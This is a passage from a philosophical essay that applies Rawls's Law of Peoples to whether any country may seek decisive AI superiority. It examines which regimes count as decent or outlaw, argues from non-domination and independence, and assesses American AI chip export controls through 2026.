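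In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Angle (2005) argues that a reformed version of democratic centralism might be legitimate by both the standards of Chinese political theory and Rawls's standard of decency. Democratic centralism is China's official principle of government, under which people contribute their views, the leadership decides, and everyone then carries out the decision. Angle examines how much pluralism a decent society can contain and which Chinese institutions might make such a system possible.

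To meet Rawls's tests, the reforms would probably have to give Uyghurs, Tibetans and independent trade unionists representative bodies that included people who shared their interests. Officials would have to answer these groups' objections, let them object again, and stop jailing people for objecting. The abuses in Xinjiang would have to stop. But China would not need competing parties, so it could in principle become decent without becoming a democracy.

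Advocates of racing care most about the test of aggression, and the evidence on it is less clear. China has fought no full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it claims Taiwan, a democracy of about 23 million people that the People's Republic has never governed. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law provides for "non-peaceful means" if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out. The Chinese government calls this an internal matter, and most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state.

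A people in Rawls's sense doesn't need recognition, though. On Freeman's reading, its members need only cooperate under the same basic institutions, and Taiwan and the mainland have had separate ones since 1949. If Taiwan is a people, an invasion would be an attack on a liberal people, and a government that launched it for territory or prestige would be an outlaw by Rawls's main definition. A standing threat to invade is weaker evidence that a government is an outlaw, because governments can threaten for decades without acting.

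China has already used force short of war in the South China Sea. It has built military bases on disputed reefs, and its coast guard has fired water cannon at Philippine vessels. In 2016 a tribunal under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified, found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights across most of that sea, but China rejected the ruling. This conduct is hard to reconcile with respect for its neighbours' independence or with the duty to keep treaties, but it still falls some way short of going to war for gain. The case that China is an outlaw therefore rests mostly on how it treats its own people, even though the main argument for racing it to AI superiority is what it might do to others.

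### The Gulf monarchies, Singapore and Vietnam

The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan writes in *International Toleration* (2005) that no real country will qualify as decent, because Rawls's categories are ideal types. But he offers the constitutions of Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia as examples that come close.

A constitution can be a poor guide to practice. Kuwait had an unusually strong elected parliament for the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. A ruler who can end consultation whenever he finds it inconvenient is not really bound by it, so Kuwait has moved towards benevolent absolutism. It may not honour enough human rights to qualify even as that, since it denies citizenship to the Bidoon, roughly 100,000 long-term residents who are stateless.

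Saudi Arabia is further from decency. Its Consultative Council is named after *shura*, an Islamic practice of consultation that Graham (2010), in *Rawls, John*, gives as an example of a consultation hierarchy. Rawls was warier, noting that rulers have often used such consultation to obtain a commitment of loyalty from subjects or to find out how strong the opposition is (p. 72, n. 12). The Saudi king appoints every member of the council, and the kingdom does not let non-Muslims worship in public.

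In Kazanistan, dissenters persuaded officials to change the rules. Saudi Arabia also changed its rules when it began to let women drive in June 2018, but only weeks earlier it had arrested and jailed several of the women who had campaigned for this.

Singapore comes much closer to decency. It threatens nobody and holds regular elections, although the same party has won all of them since 1959. In many constituencies each party must include a candidate from an ethnic minority on its slate, which is a little like the group representation Rawls describes. Singapore also permits detention without trial, and in 1972 it deregistered the Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse military service. Both are failings even by Rawls's short list of human rights, but they are much narrower than a policy of persecution.

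Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, argued that Asian societies give more weight to family and community than Western ones and should not have to adopt the same rights. Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, finds it "all too convenient" for authoritarians to claim to speak for their people's culture. He cites the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who replied that if Asians do hold these values, their governments can trust them to use their rights accordingly. But Macedo does not entirely dismiss Lee's suggestion of a second vote for every man over 40 with a family, since John Stuart Mill, a hero of liberalism, wanted extra votes for the well educated.

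Whether Vietnam counts as an outlaw state depends on how we judge its treatment of critics. It threatens none of its neighbours today. Its Communist Party allows no rival but works through official organisations for women, farmers and workers, which on paper resemble the bodies in a consultation hierarchy. In practice, the government imprisons activists and bloggers who criticise it. If we think this amounts to a systematic violation of human rights, Vietnam is an outlaw state even though it threatens no other country. Otherwise, it is closer to a benevolent absolutism, which has a right to defend itself.

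### Who should decide

Because so much is left to judgment, it matters who decides. Tan discusses the legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi's fear that Rawls's theory turns people who merely think differently into enemies of humanity. He also considers a comparison with the "standard of civilization" by which European states once decided which countries could join the international legal community. Tan thinks Rawls can answer both complaints, because the label of outlaw rests on principles that decent non-liberal peoples also accept. He adds that no state now openly rejects human rights, and that even governments that violate them feel compelled to deny it.

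This is a good answer to the charge that the standard is merely Western, but it doesn't address bias in applying it. A government racing China has an interest in finding that China is an outlaw and in overlooking similar abuses by a Gulf monarchy that buys its chips. International bodies have biases too. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the Xinjiang report. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates both voted against the debate.

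Rawls wants well-ordered peoples to form a common opinion of other regimes in a shared forum, either within the United Nations or in separate alliances, and to use it to expose abuses publicly (p. 93). He also warns of error, miscalculation and arrogance among those who propose sanctions (p. 83). The second original position supports him, because representatives who did not know whether their country would be accuser or accused would be unlikely to let the strongest country classify its rivals. They would probably insist on published evidence that the accused could answer, and on giving decent peoples a say in the verdict.

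Even a fair judgment that China is an outlaw would not be enough to justify racing for decisive AI superiority. A country can refuse to sell weapons to Saudi Arabia while selling them to Singapore, but it cannot gain decisive superiority over China without also gaining it over Singapore. Such a lead would put liberal allies, nearly decent governments and benevolent absolutisms in the same position as the outlaw, although nobody has found them guilty of anything that would justify it.

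### Why decent peoples might deserve equality

Rawls thinks decent non-liberal governments have a claim to equal standing, as liberal allies clearly do, mainly because their peoples are owed respect. If liberal peoples put political pressure on all other societies to become liberal, he thinks they will wound the self-respect of decent peoples and their members, and cause bitterness and resentment. Denying a people respect requires strong reasons, and the obvious ones don't apply to decent peoples, who honour human rights, consult their members and allow dissent (p. 61).

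He also thinks respect encourages reform. Decent societies can change in their own way, as Kazanistan did, and contempt from outside may stifle that change. Liberals who believe their institutions are better should be confident that a decent people, if others respect it, may come to see the advantages of liberal institutions for itself (p. 62).

This second argument is a prediction, and Rawls supports it mainly with an imaginary country. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies largely through pressure from their own citizens, but both had been harsh dictatorships rather than decent societies, and both depended on American protection. Their histories show that societies can reform themselves, but don't show that respect for their governments helped. But Rawls's argument from respect does not need the prediction. He insists that the case against sanctions is not only about avoiding mistakes,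 because some institutions of decent societies deserve respect in themselves (pp. 83–84).

Rawls argues that a people that denies equality to its own members can still claim equality with other peoples, because equality between groups does not depend on equality inside them. For example, it can make sense to consult the Catholic Church, which is hierarchical, and Congregational churches, which are not, as equals on some matters of policy. The same is true of universities that choose their presidents in different ways (pp. 69–70). These comparisons are imperfect, since it is much easier to leave a church than a country. That may be partly why he makes the right to emigrate essential.

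### The cosmopolitan objection and the replies

Cosmopolitans think claims of justice belong ultimately to individuals, so they think a people has no claim to respect unless it treats its members as free and equal. Macedo quotes Buchanan's charge that Rawls "gives short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities". According to Macedo, Charles Beitz thinks any theory that depends on a sharp distinction between domestic and international affairs is unstable. Tan cites Simon Caney and Thomas Pogge for the cosmopolitan view that liberal peoples should withhold full recognition from decent ones, both to affirm what justice requires and to give those peoples an incentive to become liberal.

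Tan worries about people such as a woman who can object to her inferior position only through a male head of household or a religious leader. She must go through the hierarchy she wants to challenge. Rawls's rules are somewhat better than this example implies, since they require a group's representatives to include some of its own members, and he suggests going further for women. But if the rulers hear her objection and still refuse to act, she cannot vote against them.

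Tan also attacks Rawls's analogy between toleration abroad and toleration at home. A liberal state tolerates non-liberal religions and philosophies among its citizens but does not let them replace democracy with a hierarchy, yet Rawls would have it tolerate hierarchical governments abroad. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, likewise asks why non-liberals abroad should get an accommodation that non-liberals at home do not.

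Freeman answers that people who share a society have a special relationship. They live under common laws that the state enforces and that they cannot opt out of, so they owe one another terms that all can accept as free and equal citizens. Relations between peoples are normally voluntary and rest on treaties, so other principles apply. This is reasonable for the world as Rawls imagines it, but it would become much weaker if one country gained decisive AI superiority. The more that country could force its terms on foreigners, the less voluntary their dealings would be, and the less reason it would have to say that it owed them less than its own citizens.

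Another dispute concerns the first round of the second original position, where all the parties represent liberal peoples. Tan asks why they would accept such a short list of human rights when their own societies honour a much longer one. Rawls replies that a longer list would prejudge the case against non-liberal societies. Tan thinks this reply begs the question in favour of those societies, because the principles are supposed to determine whom to tolerate, so a prior wish to tolerate decent peoples should not influence which principles are chosen.

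Freeman answers Tan's argument on Rawls's terms. Each representative cares only about just institutions in her own society, so she would agree to let each people enforce liberal rights at home, even if every society were liberal. On Freeman's account, the short list of human rights is therefore not a concession to non-liberal peoples. But a cosmopolitan will ask why the representatives should be indifferent to justice in other societies. Freeman himself says that liberal citizens care about it, even though their representatives in the thought experiment do not.

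Freeman also points out that toleration still allows citizens and private associations to criticise decent societies publicly and boycott them. Liberal governments may help democratic movements against tyrannies, but they may not try to impose liberal justice on a decent people, partly because institutions that outsiders impose rarely last. Tan replies that private criticism is irrelevant because his question is which governments international institutions should recognise as equals.

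Reidy (2004), in *Rawls on international justice*, defends Rawls more broadly. He thinks Rawls expressed his position imperfectly and incompletely, and that a fuller statement is less vulnerable to the common criticisms. He also adds arguments of his own in the same spirit.

Macedo also goes beyond Rawls by resting the case on self-government. He thinks a people deserves respect because its members make laws together, tax and sometimes conscript one another, and take responsibility for the results. Cultural diversity alone, in his view, cannot justify lower standards. If such a people gets something wrong, the mistake is "theirs to make", a phrase Macedo takes from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. But this holds only if all groups can speak for themselves and the rulers take them seriously. He suggests that women in traditional societies often want to gain power without giving up their traditions,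 and may not welcome outsiders who try to settle the matter for them.

Macedo's argument is a better answer to Buchanan's complaint than Rawls's appeal to pride and resentment, because it gives dissenters themselves a reason to care about their people's independence. It also protects fewer real governments. Singapore could make some use of it, but Saudi Arabia could not, nor could Kuwait while its parliament remains closed.

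This view does not commit cosmopolitans to letting a liberal state dominate everyone else. Tan accepts that there are good moral and practical reasons not to use military force against decent peoples, and he disagrees with Rawls mostly about criticism and recognition. American superiority would also not necessarily help the individuals Tan is worried about. A Kuwaiti woman has little say over her own government and none over the American one. If Washington could dictate terms to Kuwait, she would have a second set of rulers whom she could not vote out. She might gain if they used their power to win her rights that the emir refuses, but she could not make them do so.

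## Whether a very large lead is compatible with the equality of peoples

A liberal country could gain decisive AI superiority without using it against other countries or threatening them, and could sell them AI services at fair prices. Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary decent people, would keep its assemblies and religious laws, and its rulers would have no act to complain about. But they would know that they keep these only as long as the leading country lets them. Rawls provides arguments both for and against the view that this dependence wrongs Kazanistan.

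### Two countries that choose differently

Peoples are equal under the third principle, but Rawls never takes this to require equal wealth. He holds that inequalities between peoples are unjust only when they have unjust effects on how peoples and their members relate to one another (p. 113). Once every people has a working liberal or decent government, he sees no reason to narrow the gap in average wealth between them (p. 114).

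Rawls imagines two countries, each liberal or decent, that start with the same wealth and population (p. 117). One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other is content with a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as wealthy as the second. A principle that always moved money from richer peoples to poorer ones would tax the first country for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds this unacceptable, because both peoples were free to decide and responsible for what they chose. In a second version of the example, women in both countries have the elements of equal justice. In one country they flourish in politics and business, and the population stops growing. In the other it keeps growing because of religious and social values that the women freely hold (pp. 117–118). The first country again ends up twice as wealthy, and Rawls again thinks it has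 no duty to share that wealth with the second.

Rawls used these examples to argue against principles of global redistribution that Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge had discussed. He shared their goal of meeting everyone's basic needs (p. 116), but he thought the duty to help should end once a people can run just or decent institutions on its own (pp. 118–119). He also thought that a country's fortunes depend mainly on its political culture and much less on its natural resources (p. 117).

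The first example fits AI quite well if we replace the factories with data centres and imagine that the second country prefers human teachers and a smaller electricity grid. If its people freely made that choice, they can hardly complain that the first country discovered more drugs and grew richer. Rawls writes that inequalities of power as well as wealth are for all peoples to decide for themselves (p. 39). He expects peoples' relative success to keep changing without making their relations unjust (p. 45).

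However, the gap in his example opens slowly. If one economy gains 2 percent a year on another, its relative wealth takes about 35 years to double. If AI allowed one economy to grow by 25 percent a year while the other grew by 3 percent, the doubling would take under four years. If the two started equal, the first would be about seven times as wealthy as the second after ten years, and nearly 900 times as wealthy after 35. No large economy has kept up such growth for long, and AI may not change that, but a few years of it would open a gap that takes decades at the slower rate.

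The speed matters because Rawls assumes that the slower country can change its mind. He says a people dissatisfied with its wealth can save more or, if it cannot, borrow (p. 114). A country that waits ten years before copying the leader ends up about 18 percent poorer than the leader in the slow case and about 86 percent poorer in the fast case. In the fast case, matching the leader's growth from then on would only stop the gap from widening. The slower country might still catch up by copying the leader's technology, as South Korea did with older industries. If it cannot, one generation's preference for a quiet life will have determined the country's position in the world for all later generations.

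### When wealth becomes a power to overrule

Even a vastly richer country cannot always overrule a poorer one. In the mid-1980s the American economy was well over a hundred times the size of New Zealand's. New Zealand still refused to let American warships into its ports unless it was satisfied that they carried no nuclear weapons, which the United States would neither confirm nor deny. The United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand in 1986, but New Zealand put its ban into law the following year and has kept it since.

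New Zealand could refuse because it could do without American protection and had other countries to trade with. The United States could have applied much more pressure, but only by alarming its other allies and angering many of its own citizens. A country loses the power to refuse when it needs what the leader supplies and cannot get it elsewhere, or when the leader can use force against it with few consequences for itself. A large gap in wealth makes these conditions more likely, but no particular ratio guarantees them. A country whose banks, hospitals and army all depend on one foreign country's AI might be unable to refuse that country anything, even if the two are equally rich.

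*The Instability of The Law of Peoples and a Suggested Remedy* (McKittrick-Sweitzer, 2019) shows how a country can end up in such a position without anyone attacking it. Haplessburg, an imaginary country that lacks natural resources, joins an arrangement in which self-interested countries trade and leave one another in peace. Joining is better than isolation at first, but Haplessburg keeps losing power to the other members until it depends on them completely and has to stay even if the arrangement no longer serves its interests. Haplessburg might start a war to escape, or a stronger member might attack first because it expects Haplessburg to do so.

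Well-ordered peoples keep to fair terms because they think them right, and Haplessburg's partners are not such peoples. But McKittrick-Sweitzer argues that the Society of Peoples could turn into an arrangement like theirs, since nothing in the eight principles prevents very unequal power. The duty of assistance doesn't prevent it, because it covers only societies that cannot yet sustain just or decent institutions, and a people can be well-ordered and still much weaker than its neighbours.

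McKittrick-Sweitzer would let peoples intervene when one society imposes unjust inequalities on another, meaning inequalities the weaker side has not freely accepted. This remedy would fail against a country with decisive AI superiority, because by definition nobody could successfully intervene against it. Any rule that protects weaker peoples from such a country has to constrain it before its lead becomes decisive.

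### Formal and material equality

A defender of the lead can reply that Kazanistan is still equal in every way the third principle mentions. It has its seat in the Confederation of Peoples, Rawls's idealised United Nations (p. 42), and no treaty binds it without its signature. This is formal equality, or equality of legal rights. Material equality concerns the means people have to use their rights.

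Rawls thinks formal equality is not enough within a single society. He calls a regime that guarantees liberties but lets economic inequality grow without limit an impoverished form of liberalism, or rather not liberalism at all (p. 49). He warns that those with more wealth tend to dominate those with less and to gain increasing control over politics (p. 50). He wants citizens to have enough to make good use of their freedoms, though not necessarily equal amounts, and public financing of elections so that the rich cannot buy the government.

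Rawls then asks which of the reasons for limiting inequality at home also apply between peoples (pp. 114–115). One reason is to relieve hardship, which a country far ahead in AI can do by giving poor societies generous help. Another is that inequality can lead people to treat others as inferiors. Rawls thinks that citizens of a poorer country have no good reason to feel inferior once they have a liberal or decent government of their own, because each people can decide for itself how much wealth matters. This is a good answer about wealth, but it doesn't extend to a foreign government's ability to switch off a country's electricity, which would affect its people whatever they value.

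The remaining reason is political fairness. Elections are unfair when some candidates can buy them, even if every vote counts the same. In the Confederation of Peoples, delegates who know that one member could ruin any of the others will vote with that in mind, so equal votes will not make the process fair. Rawls says that fairness matters among peoples in a way analogous to the domestic case, though not the same (p. 115), but he doesn't explain the difference. In a footnote, he says that market transactions will stay fair only if someone maintains fair background conditions from one generation to the next, and that otherwise unjustified inequalities will gradually develop between peoples (p. 42, n. 52).

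This points to a limited kind of material equality. Each people needs enough power to refuse another's demands, but peoples do not need equal wealth, equally good AI or armies of the same size. In Rawls's example, the pastoral country presumably still has enough after its neighbour becomes twice as rich, but no people would have enough against a country with decisive superiority.

### Unchecked power as a loss of freedom

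Some philosophers, called republicans after the Roman republic, would say that Kazanistan has already lost part of its freedom. They define freedom as the absence of domination, and they think a person can be dominated without any interference. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes but could at any moment. The slave can do as he likes, but he is not free because he depends on his master's continuing goodwill.

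Republican theorists have long applied the same idea to countries. Enroth, in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, quotes the historian Quentin Skinner's account of a free state as one that depends only on the will of its own citizens. Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, argues for a world in which states do not dominate their own members and no other state, international agency or multinational corporation dominates a people.

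Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, explains why power matters even when nobody uses it. The weaker party tries to please the stronger one because it cannot be sure what the stronger one will do, and others doubt that the weaker party speaks freely. Pettit regards this loss of standing as the worst part, because a dominated person can no longer command attention and respect. Countries can lose standing in the same way. In one of Gädeke's examples, a government gives up its plan for free health care and cuts public spending without being ordered to, because it expects that powerful outsiders would accept nothing else.

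*How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (Ronzoni 2024) describes similar cases in today's economy. Governments keep labour standards low because corporations might move elsewhere, often without any corporation threatening to. Elections continue, but the most important decisions no longer depend on them. Ronzoni concludes that a country can be formally sovereign, and face no open interference, without being free. A government that depended on a decisively superior neighbour might likewise choose its phone networks, alliances and United Nations votes by guessing what the neighbour wanted.

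Republican theorists disagree about which countries can complain of domination. According to Gädeke, Pettit thinks only states that represent their people can make this complaint, although he seems willing to include some undemocratic states if they govern effectively and without oppression. Kazanistan would probably qualify. Pettit fears that protecting oppressive states from outside control would leave their rulers free to commit murder. Gädeke would include every state, because a people under a bad government still has the power to found a better one, and whoever dominates the state also dominates the people in their use of that power. If a foreign country could dictate terms to China, for example, Chinese reformers would have to win its consent as well as overcome the Communist Party. Weakening an oppressive regime therefore need not free its people, though this doesn't settle how to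 treat such a regime.

The main difficulty for republicans is that power is unequal everywhere. The United States could have overpowered New Zealand in 1986, so on a strict reading of republican theory, New Zealand was not free even while it was turning American ships away. On that reading, perhaps only a world government could make small countries free. That would be a reason to reject the theory, especially for anyone who shares Rawls's fear that a world government would become a despotism.

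Republicans can answer that domination comes in degrees. Other trading partners, the reactions of American allies, and the existence of a rival superpower gave New Zealand some protection. Ronzoni rejects a global republic and wants international institutions just strong enough to protect every country's ability to govern itself. Her proposal works only if some protection is possible. A country with decisive superiority could ignore allies, courts and rivals, so the republican complaint is much stronger against it than against an ordinary great power.

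Someone can accept this complaint and still keep Rawls's view of wealth. *A normative foundation for statism* (2019), for example, defends the view that the global order should keep states from dominating one another but need not aim at political and economic equality between them.

### What independence covers

Rawls's first principle requires peoples to respect one another's freedom and independence, but he never defines independence. If he means only freedom from interference, a leading state that leaves Kazanistan alone has respected its independence. But the state may already have violated it if he means something closer to the republican idea of not being subject to another's power to interfere.

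Some evidence supports the broader reading. If a people were independent whenever nobody interfered with it, the first principle would add little to the fourth, which already rules out intervention. Rawls also objects to pressure short of an attack. He allows a liberal people to go to war against a state that presses it harshly to accept oppressive terms, and cites Germany's demand to France before the First World War (p. 48, n. 60). If two liberal societies want to merge, voters in each must first discuss the decision thoroughly and approve it (p. 43, n. 53), which suggests that only a people itself can give up control of its future. He also writes that societies can do what the Law of Peoples requires without submitting to "a position of inferiority or domination" (p. 121).

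But that last remark is about what the rules demand of a society, and Rawls does not say there how much power its neighbours may have. When he discusses domination as a motive, he means the pleasure of actually exercising power over others (p. 47). The overlap between the first and fourth principles may mean little, since he took the list from traditional international law and calls some of the principles on it superfluous among well-ordered peoples (p. 37).

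Rawls's acceptance of nuclear weapons is a bigger problem for the republican reading. A people that keeps them to deter outlaw states could also use them to destroy any decent people that has none. If the mere capacity to do terrible harm violated others' independence, Rawls would have had to condemn keeping these weapons, or at least explain why the danger from outlaw states excuses having that capacity even towards decent peoples, but he does neither.

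Independence in Rawls's sense therefore seems to rule out threats and heavy pressure, but not every capacity to cause harm. Decisive AI superiority would probably be incompatible with it, even though a nuclear arsenal is not. Nuclear weapons are too destructive to be of much use in winning ordinary disputes, as the United States found with New Zealand. AI could be far more selective. The leading state might close one port for a week, read a cabinet's messages before a negotiation, or ruin a single minister. Kazanistan's rulers would feel pressure from a neighbour with that power in every dispute, even if it never made a threat. This is a plausible extension of what Rawls wrote, but his text alone does not prove it.

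### Which rule representatives would choose

When the text leaves a principle's meaning open, Rawls would have us ask which reading the parties in the second original position would choose. We can offer them a permissive rule, which would let any people seek decisive AI superiority as long as it does not attack or coerce anyone, and a restrictive rule, which would forbid all peoples to seek it. Each representative knows that AI might enable one country to overrule the rest, but she does not know whether that country would be her own.

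A people's representative wants to protect its territory, safety and free institutions, and to have other peoples recognise her people as an equal. If everyone obeys the restrictive rule, she already has all of this, so leading would add little. Under the permissive rule, she could lose all of it if another people took the lead.

A rough calculation shows how lopsided this is. Suppose there are *n* peoples and each has the same chance of becoming the leader. Let *G* be what the leader gains, *L* what a follower loses if the leader uses its power against it, and *p* the chance that it does. On average, the permissive rule is better for a people only if

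*G* > (*n* − 1) × *p* × *L*.

With 100 peoples and a *p* of just 1 percent, *G* has to be at least 99 percent of *L*, so leading the world would have to be worth about as much to a people as keeping its independence. A state that enjoys ruling others might accept that, but the representative of a people has no reason to. These numbers are only illustrative. Rawls gives the parties no information about probabilities, which would probably make the representative more cautious.

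*p* is above zero even though all the parties in the first round represent liberal peoples, which have no wish to dominate anyone. A country can lose its liberal constitution and keep its lead. Even while the constitution lasts, its government may act abroad without its citizens' knowledge, as Rawls thinks the American government did in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. Even a perfectly trustworthy leading country would leave the others without the equal standing that a people wants for its own sake.

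A benevolent leader might also protect the other peoples and keep the peace among them, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States would. That could appeal to a small people with dangerous neighbours. A representative might well accept a protector that her people could later dismiss, as many small countries have accepted alliances, but nobody could dismiss a protector with decisive superiority.

The better argument for the permissive rule is that it might bring faster progress in medicine and energy, from which followers would benefit too. The representatives would not want to lose that, just as they would not want to stop Rawls's first country from industrialising. But the benefits come from AI itself, which a carefully worded rule could still allow. They would probably agree to let any people develop AI and grow as rich as it can, provided that it does not seek the power to overrule others.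 This rule would be difficult to apply because the same data centre can be used to design drugs and weapons, so they would probably also want inspections or some other evidence of what each country was building. All this assumes that others obey the rule. If an outlaw state might not, the right of self-defence also has to be considered.

The permissive rule would also do harm before anyone won. Rawls writes that the interests typical of states, such as greater relative economic strength, tend to threaten the safety of other states and peoples "whether they are expansionist or not" (pp. 28–29). "They" could refer to the interests or to the other countries. If it refers to the interests, a drive for relative strength is a threat even without a plan to take territory. If it refers to the countries, the drive threatens peaceful countries as well as aggressive ones. Kazanistan would have reason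 to worry on either reading.

In this passage, Rawls is describing states in his special sense, so he does not condemn every country that would like to grow faster than its neighbours. But neighbours often cannot tell whether a country is a state in that sense. They may arm themselves or find a powerful patron as a precaution, and the leading country may treat that as a reason to go faster.

### Leads that nobody sought

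In the two-country example, the first country wanted to be richer, not to get ahead of the second, and it would presumably have been just as happy if its neighbour had industrialised too. A country could reach decisive AI superiority in the same way, without intending to, by improving its models for hospitals and factories until no other country could resist it. Since Rawls distinguishes peoples from states largely by what they want, such a country could still be a people. A country that built the same models so that it could overrule others could not be a people, even if it never overruled anyone, because it would already have stopped treating them as equals.

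We can often tell whether a country wants superiority itself by asking whether it would lose what it was after if others caught up. A country that wants a cure for cancer would not, because it still has the cure when a second country finds one. By this test, Trump's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance is that of a state rather than a people, in Rawls's terms, since two countries cannot both have it. But politicians exaggerate, and his government's actual policy is less consistent. Amodei's "robust military superiority" also fails the test with respect to everyone outside the coalition he proposes, but its purpose is largely protective, so his case depends on what self-defence permits.

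The leader could invoke the first principle to defend its own freedom to develop whatever technology it likes, but Rawls limits that freedom. He writes that no people has a right to self-determination at the expense of subjugating another people (p. 38). His example is the American South, which in his view had no right to secede in 1860–61 because it did so to preserve slavery. A country does not subjugate anyone by growing rich, so it can keep developing the technology. But it cannot appeal to its own independence to justify trying to make others unable to refuse its demands.

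A leading country's good motives don't protect the countries behind it. Kazanistan is as much at the mercy of a country that became supreme by accident as of one that planned it, and republicans would say that it is equally unfree in both cases. The supremacy also cannot stay accidental for long. Once a government can see that its next few data centres will leave other countries unable to refuse it, building them means choosing that power along with the medicines and the growth. The parties in the second original position would hardly require it to give up the medicines, but they would probably require it to accept limits on its power early, while other countries are still strong enough to hold it to its promises.

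## Non-intervention, export controls and rewards for political reform

A country can interfere with other peoples long before its lead in AI becomes decisive. The United States already decides who may buy the best AI chips, and it could use this control to demand political changes from buyers. Rawls's fourth principle is non-intervention. Whether it rules out an export control depends on what counts as intervention and on the control's purpose.

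### What counts as intervention

For Rawls, intervention includes sanctions as well as military force. Toleration, as he defines it, excludes sanctions meant to change a decent people (p. 59). He also says that a society's respect for human rights is enough to rule out forceful intervention, in which he includes diplomatic and economic sanctions (p. 80). A trade embargo to make Kazanistan hold elections would therefore violate the fourth principle. Criticism would not, because liberal peoples have a right to object to how decent societies live, which Rawls thinks is fully consistent with those societies' liberties (p. 84).

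The protection on page 80 covers more countries than the one on page 59. Other countries need not treat a benevolent absolutism as an equal, but they may not use sanctions to force it to reform if it honours human rights. An outlaw state has much less protection. Well-ordered peoples may deny it economic assistance and exclude it from arrangements that benefit their members (p. 93), and in grave cases they may intervene by force (p. 81).

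Wilkins (2007) argues in *Principles for The Law of Peoples* that the eight principles depend for much of their force on a lexical ordering, in which a lower principle applies only once the higher ones are satisfied. In the ordering he proposes, non-intervention applies only once the duty to honour human rights is met. Rawls lists non-intervention fourth and human rights sixth, but he never says that the numbers are a ranking, and his remarks about outlaw states fit Wilkins's order better than the order of his list.

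But a strict version of this order would go too far. Singapore's treatment of Jehovah's Witnesses violates a human right, but Rawls reserves coercive intervention for grave cases (p. 38), and this is hardly one. Wilkins also points to practical difficulties with intervening to protect human rights. And a country whose abuses justify outside measures to stop them is still protected against other measures. If a government tortures prisoners, other countries may press it to stop, but that does not generally permit them to keep its people poor.

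### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying that China could use the chips for weapons and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the country had once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In October 2023 the government extended the licensing to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam, largely to stop chips from reaching China through them.

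In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled chip exports worldwide on grounds of national security and foreign policy. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

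The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In a statement quoted by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, it complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". A follower of Rawls could have made the same complaint. But the administration also promised a replacement that "ensures American AI dominance", which is unlikely to reassure those countries.

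The United States then made deals with individual governments. It agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE that same month, and in November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Since July 2026 the Emirati government and approved companies have been able to buy AI chips without individual licences. Varghese reports in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* that the change also covers commercial satellites, civil nuclear technology and some military equipment. The official reasons listed by the law firm Baker McKenzie include the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its role during Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and its commitment to export controls, but not political reform.

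The United States also loosened its policy towards China. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. A rule in the Federal Register the following month capped shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, among other conditions. According to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026), American companies asked to send Chinese firms more than 3.4 million chips over six months. The government approved about a quarter of these, including some for firms that the Pentagon believed had links to the Chinese military.

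The November 2026 rule tightened controls again, mostly on third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), supplying American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now requires a licence if the seller knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a data centre. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule also formally abolished most of the tiered scheme.

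The government singled out those five countries over "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). The worry has some basis, since Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### Withholding for security and withholding to force change

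International law has its own test of intervention, which comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government and mined the country's harbours. The International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion over a matter that a state has the right to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and arming the rebels clearly met that test.

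The United States had also stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut the country's sugar quota by 90 percent and then banned trade altogether. The Court did not regard these economic measures as a breach of the duty of non-intervention, because a state need not continue to trade with another unless it has promised to. It did find that the trade ban violated a 1956 treaty between the two countries. The treaty allowed measures necessary to protect essential security interests, but the Court did not accept that the ban was necessary.

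Rawls is stricter than the Court about trade. On his account, an embargo meant to change a decent people's institutions is a wrongful sanction even if no treaty forbids it. But he and the Court agree that a people should decide its own institutions, and this helps distinguish between the conditions a seller might attach to chips. Singapore could agree to guard the chips, report where they are and not resell them without changing anything else about how it governs itself. If the United States refused to sell until Singapore relaxed its press laws, it would be using a sanction to change Singapore's institutions.

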